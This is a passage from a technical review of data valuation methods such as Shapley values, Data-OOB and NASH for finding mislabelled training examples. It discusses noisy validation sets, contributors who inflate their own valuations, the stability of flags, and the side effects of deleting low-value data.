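The proposed correction treats the two groups separately. It counts a validation example as a boundary example if its five nearest training examples have sufficiently mixed labels. For each training example $i$, it averages the contributions over the boundary group ($s_i^B$) and over the rest ($s_i^N$), then computes

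$$\tilde{s}_i = \lambda\left[\mu_B + \alpha_B (s_i^B - \mu_B)\right] + (1-\lambda)\left[\mu_N + \alpha_N (s_i^N - \mu_N)\right] + b$$

$\lambda$ is the share of validation examples in the boundary group, and $\mu_B$ and $\mu_N$ are the average scores in each group. The factors $\alpha_B$ and $\alpha_N$ stretch the scores so that their spread matches their spread with the clean validation set. The constant $b$ shifts the scores so that the same share is positive as before the noise.

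Shen and colleagues report that, on synthetic data and six real datasets, the corrected values closely match the clean ones in spread and in the number of positive values. But the formula sets the share of positive values to the clean figure by design, and it adjusts the spread directly. It also needs the values from the clean validation set, and anyone who has those can use them instead of the corrected ones. Stretching the values also cannot restore the order of the training examples within each group.

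Shen and colleagues didn't test whether noise makes mislabelled examples harder to find. Shrinking every value by the same factor wouldn't change the ranking. A rule that flags everything at or below zero would flag more examples, presumably including more correct ones. The reshuffling could damage the ranking, but for each validation example, KNN-Shapley still gives training examples with the matching label higher values than the others. Moderate noise may therefore change the values more than it hurts detection.

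### Wrong labels in the validation set

Systematic errors in the validation labels are more dangerous than random ones, which only weaken the signal. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) gives an example with small photographs, where 40% of the training and validation labels were wrong and the chance of an error depended on the image. Two classifiers were 65.8% and 69.9% accurate on the true labels, but 46.5% and 45.9% accurate on the noisy validation labels, so the worse classifier scored higher.

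Random label errors at the same rate would probably have preserved the order of the two classifiers. With ten classes, their expected scores would be about 41.0% and 43.3% if their mistakes were unrelated to the label errors. Both scored higher, which suggests that they had learned some of the labelling errors and that the worse classifier had learned more of them. Data values computed on such a validation set could therefore be higher for training examples that lead a model to learn those errors.

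*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) argues, more optimistically, that even a small noisy validation set is reliable for choosing between models, which matters because many users have no clean one. However, one of the two theorems behind this claim concerns how closely the measured accuracy matches accuracy on the *noisy* population. Data valuation is also harder than choosing between finished models, because it has to measure the much smaller effect of a single example.

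Most of the methods therefore need a clean dataset to find the bad examples in a larger one, and the clean set may have to be bigger than users expect. Just and colleagues used LAVA to look for wrong labels in 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, a quarter of them mislabelled. They first gave it 10,000 clean validation images, and it found nearly as many errors with 5,000. With 2,000 or fewer, its detection rate fell by more than half, although with 500 it still did better than the other methods they compared. To get close to LAVA's best performance, a user would have to check one image for every ten in the training set.

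Mai and colleagues point out that people can use checked examples to score the noisy data and then add those examples to the training set. George and colleagues' objection that people could train on the checked examples directly therefore doesn't rule out valuation. Detectors such as Data-OOB need no validation set, but they rely on most of the training labels being right.

### Contributors who raise their own value

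The people who supply the data can also change its value. Suppose two companies' datasets are useless separately but together produce a model worth 1. Each company gets a Shapley value of 1/2. If one company splits its data between two accounts, so that all three datasets are needed, each account gets 1/3 and that company gets 2/3 for the same data. Burnat and Davidson (2026) consider this kind of split in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* and prove that no payment rule can give every account exactly its Shapley value and also prevent such gains.

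One experiment used eight simulated providers with 60 examples each. A provider that split its data between three accounts raised its total Shapley value by 60%, and one that also duplicated examples raised it by 74%. With Data Banzhaf, both changes lowered the total. A provider that corrupted its labels still kept 57% of the Shapley value it had with the original labels, so a dataset with many wrong labels can have a positive value overall.

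Their defence groups near-identical examples together and values each group once. This removed the gain from duplicates but not the gain from splitting, because the separate accounts held different examples. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) deals with splitting by valuing each example individually and adding up each provider's values. A search for individual bad examples already values them individually, so opening more accounts wouldn't help a contributor avoid it.

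Contributors have more control if they keep their data on their own computers and take part in training remotely. When the server asks for models trained on different subsets, it can't see what data they use. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation*, show how an attacker can exploit this by improving its data for subsets whose utility counts towards its value and spoiling it for subsets whose utility counts against it. To inflate a leave-one-out value, for example, the attacker sabotages the model whenever one of its blocks of data is missing, which makes that block look indispensable. The final model is unaffected because the server trains it before the valuation starts. The attack raised Shapley values by up to 210% and leave-one-out values by four orders of magnitude. Zheng and colleagues propose a modified Shapley value under which honest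 reporting is the best strategy.

A contributor can also raise their payment by altering the examples themselves. Many attribution methods give unusual examples more influence, and Wang and Deng (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, used this to increase a contributor's payment by 185% to 643% in tests on images and text. All these attacks aim at higher payments, and no published test seems to show how easily a contributor could use them to keep mislabelled examples above a filter's cutoff.

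### Making the flags more stable

The most direct remedy is to repeat the valuation with other reasonable settings and see which flags remain. Tang and colleagues did this in their study of chest X-rays, using other model architectures and test sets. Diehl and Wilson suspect that most researchers skip this step because even one valuation takes so much computing. Changing the algorithm means training all the models again, but the user can change the metric without retraining by scoring the same models with accuracy, F1 and log-loss.

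Tamine and colleagues offer a way to check many metrics at once. For a two-class problem, they compute two values for each example, one based on the model's true positive rate and one on its rate of positive predictions. Accuracy, F1 and several other metrics are approximately weighted sums of these two rates. Their robustness score, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how far the weights can change, on average, before a chosen number of pairs of examples swap order. Computing it requires no further training. On data about *Titanic* passengers, with a limit of 500 swaps among the 4,950 possible pairs, the score was 0.06 for the Shapley value and 0.44 for Data Banzhaf. The score doesn't cover log-loss, where Data Banzhaf lost its advantage.

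Using ranks instead of raw values removes the effect of shrinking or rescaling, but not of reordering. Leave-one-out has the most stable ranking in some respects, since its order doesn't depend on how the user scores small subsets or on whether they use squared error or its square root. This stability doesn't make it good at detecting wrong labels.

Averaging over runs reduces the instability that comes from chance. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning*, found that sampled estimates can give two identical training examples different values. The variance of an estimate is inversely proportional to the number of independent samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. Zhou, Xu and colleagues save computing by taking more samples for the examples with the least reliable estimates. *A Distributional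 Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) also averages each example's value over the other examples that could have been in the dataset.

Repeating the valuation more times doesn't show which metric to use. Averaging an example's Shapley values under two metrics doesn't avoid the choice, because the result equals its Shapley value under the average of those metrics, which is another choice of utility. A stricter option is to flag only the examples that fall in the bottom group under every setting. This should reduce false alarms caused by one unusual setting, but it would also miss some errors.

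When money depends on data values, the people affected need to agree on the utility before anyone computes the values. Diehl and Wilson suggest recording how the utility was chosen or setting standards for each field. A reviewer looking for wrong labels has an easier task, because they can check a doubtful flag by looking at the example.

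## What happens when low-value examples are deleted?

Deleting low-value examples can improve a model if many of them have wrong labels. If most of the data is sound, the remaining examples may be no better than a random selection of the same size, and most of the deleted ones may come from rare classes. Ranking bad examples below good ones is enough to find them, but choosing the best training set also requires knowing which good examples duplicate one another, and a single number per example doesn't contain that information.

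### Different utilities, identical values

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with three data suppliers and a validation set that covers three sources, A, B and C, equally. In the first case, each supplier has data from a different source. In the second, suppliers 1 and 2 both have data from A and B, and supplier 3 has data from C. If a model gets a source right only after training on it, the utilities are:

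| Suppliers used | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Second case | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first case, every supplier always adds 1/3, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. In the second, supplier 1 adds 2/3 to the empty set, an average of 1/3 to a single supplier (0 to supplier 2 and 2/3 to supplier 3), and 0 to the two together. Its Shapley value is the average of these three numbers, which is 1/3. Supplier 2 is interchangeable with supplier 1, and supplier 3 adds 1/3 to every subset, so all three values are again 1/3.

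Suppose a buyer can afford only two suppliers. In the first case, the buyer can choose any pair. In the second, dropping supplier 1 or 2 leaves the utility at 1, but dropping supplier 3 lowers it to 2/3. The Shapley values are the same in both cases, so the buyer can't tell from them when dropping supplier 3 would lower the utility.

Theorem 3 in the same paper generalizes this. For any list of Shapley values and any two subsets of the data, there are two utility functions that both produce those values but rank the two subsets in opposite orders. With three or more examples, the only exception is comparing the full set with the empty set, because the values must sum to the difference in utility between them. The values hold too little information to determine the other rankings. Twenty examples, for instance, have over a million non-empty subsets, each with its own utility, but only 20 values.

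Theorem 2 applies this to any rule that compares two subsets using only their Shapley values, such as choosing the subset with the larger total. Suppose the rule picks the first subset with probability $h$ for a given list of values. It is right with probability $h$ if the first subset is better, and with probability $1-h$ if the second is. Both cases are possible with the same list, so the success rates the rule can guarantee in the two cases add up to at most 1, which is the total for a coin toss.

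Wang and colleagues extend the result to other semivalues, including Data Banzhaf and leave-one-out. For leave-one-out, there must be a further exception for single deletions, because its values directly give the effect of deleting any one example, though not of deleting two at once. In the second case above, suppliers 1 and 2 both have a leave-one-out value of zero, but deleting both lowers the utility from 1 to 1/3.

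### Why detection can still work

The theorems allow any utility, including ones that no real dataset and model would produce. Mixed-quality data is more predictable. If replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers utility, the Shapley value can't rank the bad one higher, as the earlier theorem showed. In the example of the three suppliers, all the data is good. The values fail to show which of it is redundant, but someone looking for wrong labels doesn't need to know that.

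Wang and colleagues also describe a class of utilities for which Shapley selection is optimal at every size:

$$U(S) = f\Big(w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i\Big)$$

Each example has a fixed weight $w_i$, and $f$ never decreases. The second case with the suppliers can't have this form. Alone, supplier 3 is worth less than supplier 2, so it would need a smaller weight, but it is worth more than supplier 2 when combined with supplier 1, so it would also need a larger one. A mixture of clean and mislabelled examples comes closer to this form, because the clean ones can have large weights and the mislabelled ones small weights.

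In one set of experiments, researchers trained logistic regressions on the examples with the highest Shapley values and compared the results with those from 50,000 random subsets of each size. On data without added errors, Shapley selection did at best slightly better than the average random subset, and far worse than the best one. With many flipped labels, it matched or beat the best of the 50,000. However, the researchers measured accuracy on the same validation set they had used to compute the values, so some of the improvement might not carry over to new data.

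The same paper proposes a way to predict whether selection will work. It fits a function of the form above to the utilities already computed for the Shapley values, and measures how much of their variation the function fails to explain. On noisy versions of the same dataset, selection worked well when this error was low. When the error was high, selection worked only sometimes.

### The best detector is poor at finding the best examples

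OpenDataVal, the benchmark described earlier, has two tests of how well data values identify useful examples. In the removal test, Jiang and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels, deleted the highest-valued examples first, and retrained the model as they went. Accuracy should fall quickly if those examples really are the most helpful. In the addition test, they built a training set from the lowest-valued examples upward, so good values should keep accuracy low for longer. Their summary compares each method with random values:

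| Method | Finding wrong labels | Removing the highest values | Adding the lowest values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-OOB | Much better | No better | Much better |
| Shapley value, KNN-Shapley, Beta Shapley | Better | Much better | Much better |
| DVRL | Better | Better | Much better |
| Average marginal effect | No better | Much better | Better |
| Leave-one-out, Data Banzhaf, influence score, LAVA | No better | Better | Better |
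| Volume-based Shapley | No better | No better | No better |

Data-OOB was the best at finding wrong labels, but it often did worse than random in the removal test, probably because it gives its top scores to examples whose labels are easy to predict from the others. Those examples tend to have many near-copies, so removing them has little effect on the model. The average marginal effect, by contrast, was good at finding the most helpful examples but no better than guessing at finding wrong labels.

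Neither test measures the effect of deleting only the lowest-valued examples. The addition test shows that low-valued examples make a poor training set by themselves. They could still be useful alongside the others, as a few examples of a rare class often are.

### Choosing examples that complement one another

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, argue that the single number is the problem. An example may help with some validation examples and not with others, and its Shapley value averages over all of them. Their method, NASH, keeps a separate value for each validation example. In the second case with the suppliers, separate values for each source would be:

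| Supplier | Value for A | Value for B | Value for C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

The averages are equal, but the separate values show that suppliers 1 and 2 offer the same thing. Computing the separate values requires no extra training runs, because measuring a model's accuracy already involves checking its prediction on every validation example.

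NASH then looks for the subset $M$ of a given size that maximises

$$\sum_{v \in V} -\exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{i \in M} \phi_i(v)\Big)$$

where $\phi_i(v)$ is the value of training example $i$ for validation example $v$. The exponential makes extra credit worth less where the total is already high, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly it fades. The method starts with nothing and repeatedly adds the example that increases the sum most. After supplier 1, adding supplier 2 would bring the totals for A, B and C to 1, 1 and 0. Adding supplier 3 would bring them to 1/2, 1/2 and 1. With $\lambda = 1$ the sums are -1.74 and -1.58, so NASH picks supplier 3, and it would do so for any positive $\lambda$.

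The theory behind NASH assumes that a training example never helps with a particular validation example in one subset and harms it in another. On a wind dataset, no training example broke this assumption in more than 0.16% of sampled contributions. If most contributions were zero, this is weaker evidence, because a zero can't break the assumption. The paper then derives a limit on how often the total value for a validation example would wrongly predict whether the model gets it right. For a choice of 400 examples from 2,000, the paper reports a limit of about 0.4%, but putting its listed figures into its formula gives about 50%, so the case for NASH rests on its experiments.

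In those experiments, Tian and colleagues trained logistic regressions on 200 examples and fine-tuned two language models, BERT and Llama-2-7B, on several thousand. Without added errors, ordinary Shapley selection was sometimes no better than random selection. It did better on some of the language datasets, perhaps because their quality was already uneven. NASH beat both Shapley and random selection at every size in the main tests. When the researchers added wrong labels, Shapley selection improved, but NASH stayed ahead. They report the gains as curves of validation accuracy, the same measure that NASH is designed to raise. Once the values were available, choosing 10,000 of 20,000 examples took about 53 seconds.

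NASH leaves out mislabelled examples because they have low values for nearly every validation example. It also leaves out good examples that repeat what it has already selected, so an example it leaves out is not necessarily mislabelled.

### Who gets deleted by mistake

In *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, Naggita and LaChance (2025) studied the side effects of deleting low-value examples from nine small tabular datasets, including credit records, medical records and climate simulations. They blanked out 1, 10 or 30% of the entries in one or two columns, in three patterns, and handled the gaps in 12 ways, such as filling in the column average or dropping the column. They then used logistic regression to compute leave-one-out values and both of Ghorbani and Zou's Shapley estimates. They also tested Data Banzhaf, class-wise Shapley and a fairness-based score on some of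 the datasets.

The treatment of missing entries changed the rankings a lot. On data about contraceptive use, with 30% of entries missing, the Shapley rankings after two of the treatments had a Kendall correlation of only 0.32. On diabetes data, leave-one-out rankings from different treatments were mostly negatively correlated. Naggita and LaChance call the changes in rank statistically significant, but a low p-value in their test shows that two rankings are related, not that they differ. Some of the disagreement is probably sampling error in the Shapley estimates. Still, someone who computes values before filling in missing entries could delete examples that would have had high values afterwards.

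Deletion also made the classes less balanced. With truncated Monte Carlo, removing the lowest-valued 20% of examples lowered the ratio of the rarest class to the most common on seven to nine of the nine datasets, depending on how missing entries were treated. With the gradient-based Shapley estimate, the ratio fell on nearly all of them under every treatment. With leave-one-out, it fell on about half, roughly as often as random deletion would lower it in a two-class dataset.

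Using accuracy as the utility helps explain this. In the climate data, 91.3% of simulations succeeded and the rest crashed. Always predicting success is therefore about 91% accurate, so training on a crash example can correct few predictions and spoil many. Deleting the lowest-valued examples removed mainly crashes and at first lowered accuracy, while deleting the highest-valued examples at first raised it. The validation set had only 108 examples, so each prediction changed accuracy by almost a percentage point. On German credit data, where the classes were more even, deleting low-valued examples raised accuracy and deleting high-valued ones lowered it, as intended. Class-wise Shapley values kept the ratio of successes to crashes in the climate data about the same.

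In the German credit data, deleting low-value examples with either Shapley estimate reduced the balance between the sexes in all 108 combinations of missing entries and treatments, but never reduced the balance between age groups. All 108 are variants of one dataset, so the results show that the effect is stable there but don't show that it is common elsewhere.

Naggita and LaChance also measured a fairness gap, which is the difference between groups in true positive rate or in false positive rate, whichever is larger. Deleting examples by their truncated Monte Carlo values narrowed the gap between the sexes in only nine of the 108 combinations, but narrowed the gap between age groups in about two thirds. The paper's general statement that deletion worsens fairness is therefore too strong. The paper also doesn't establish which deleted examples had wrong labels, so it can't show how many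 deletions were mistakes.

As a remedy, they propose the DValCard, a short document to accompany any use of data values. It records the data, the pre-processing, the valuation method, the intended use and the ethical risks, and they encourage users to report performance before and after acting on the values. Their sample card covers handwritten digits. The lowest-valued fifth of the examples contained a disproportionate number of 3s, 4s, 5s and 6s, and deleting it lowered accuracy, so the card includes a warning against using those values to choose a subset.

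Correct examples that are hard to predict are also at risk of deletion. Suppose a training set has 99 ordinary pictures of cats and dogs and one correctly labelled picture of a hairless cat, and any model that hasn't seen that picture calls hairless cats dogs. Data-OOB gives the hairless cat picture a score of zero, the same as a mislabelled picture would get. If 1% of the validation pictures are hairless cats, the picture adds about 0.01 to the utility of most subsets, so its Shapley value is about 0.01, roughly twice the average. If the validation set has no hairless cats, its value falls to about zero, below the other correct pictures. A checked validation set can therefore protect a rare example only if it contains similar ones.

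The dark CIFAR-10 pictures and the genuine spam messages mentioned earlier are real cases of correct examples that a detector flagged.

### Deletion, relabelling, down-weighting and review

Deletion isn't the only way to act on a flag. The label can change, automatically or after a person has checked it, or the example can stay in the training set with less weight. The best choice depends on how many flags are right. Suppose a detector catches 65% of wrong labels and flags 8% of correct ones, the rates worked out earlier for Food-101N. In a two-class dataset of 1,000 examples, these shares of wrong labels would remain:

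| Action on flagged examples | Starting from 20% wrong | Starting from 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 2.0% |
| Half weight in training | 15.0% | 1.4% |
| Automatic switch to the other label | 13.4% | 8.5% |
| Deletion | 8.7% | 0.8% |
| Correction by a reviewer who makes no mistakes | 7.0% | 0.7% |

Switching labels automatically does more harm than good if most of the flags are wrong. At the lower error rate, it would correct 13 labels and spoil 78. Switching is harder still with more than two classes, because the detector must also supply the right new label. Deletion comes close to perfect review on this measure, but it also removes 64 correct examples at the higher error rate and 78 at the lower one, and these are likely to be rare and difficult examples. Review keeps them, but requires 194 checks at the higher error rate and 91 at the lower one.

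In the earlier tests on real errors, deletion raised accuracy by about two to four percentage points at best. It can also hurt performance badly. GPT-Neo lost 26 points when Kang and colleagues dropped demonstrations that looked doubtful but were correct. Their label repair helped on the same task, but that experiment started from a different error rate and chose demonstrations differently, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much better repair is than deletion.

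There is less evidence on down-weighting low-value examples than on deleting them. DVRL learns a weight for each training example, but OpenDataVal used those weights only to rank examples, so its results don't show whether a model trained with the weights does better than one trained after deletion.

The closest evidence on reviewing flagged examples comes from George and colleagues, who found that correcting the most suspicious labels usually helped more than correcting random ones. Their experiment assumed a reviewer who is always right, but real reviewers will make some mistakes, especially on the difficult examples that detectors tend to flag.
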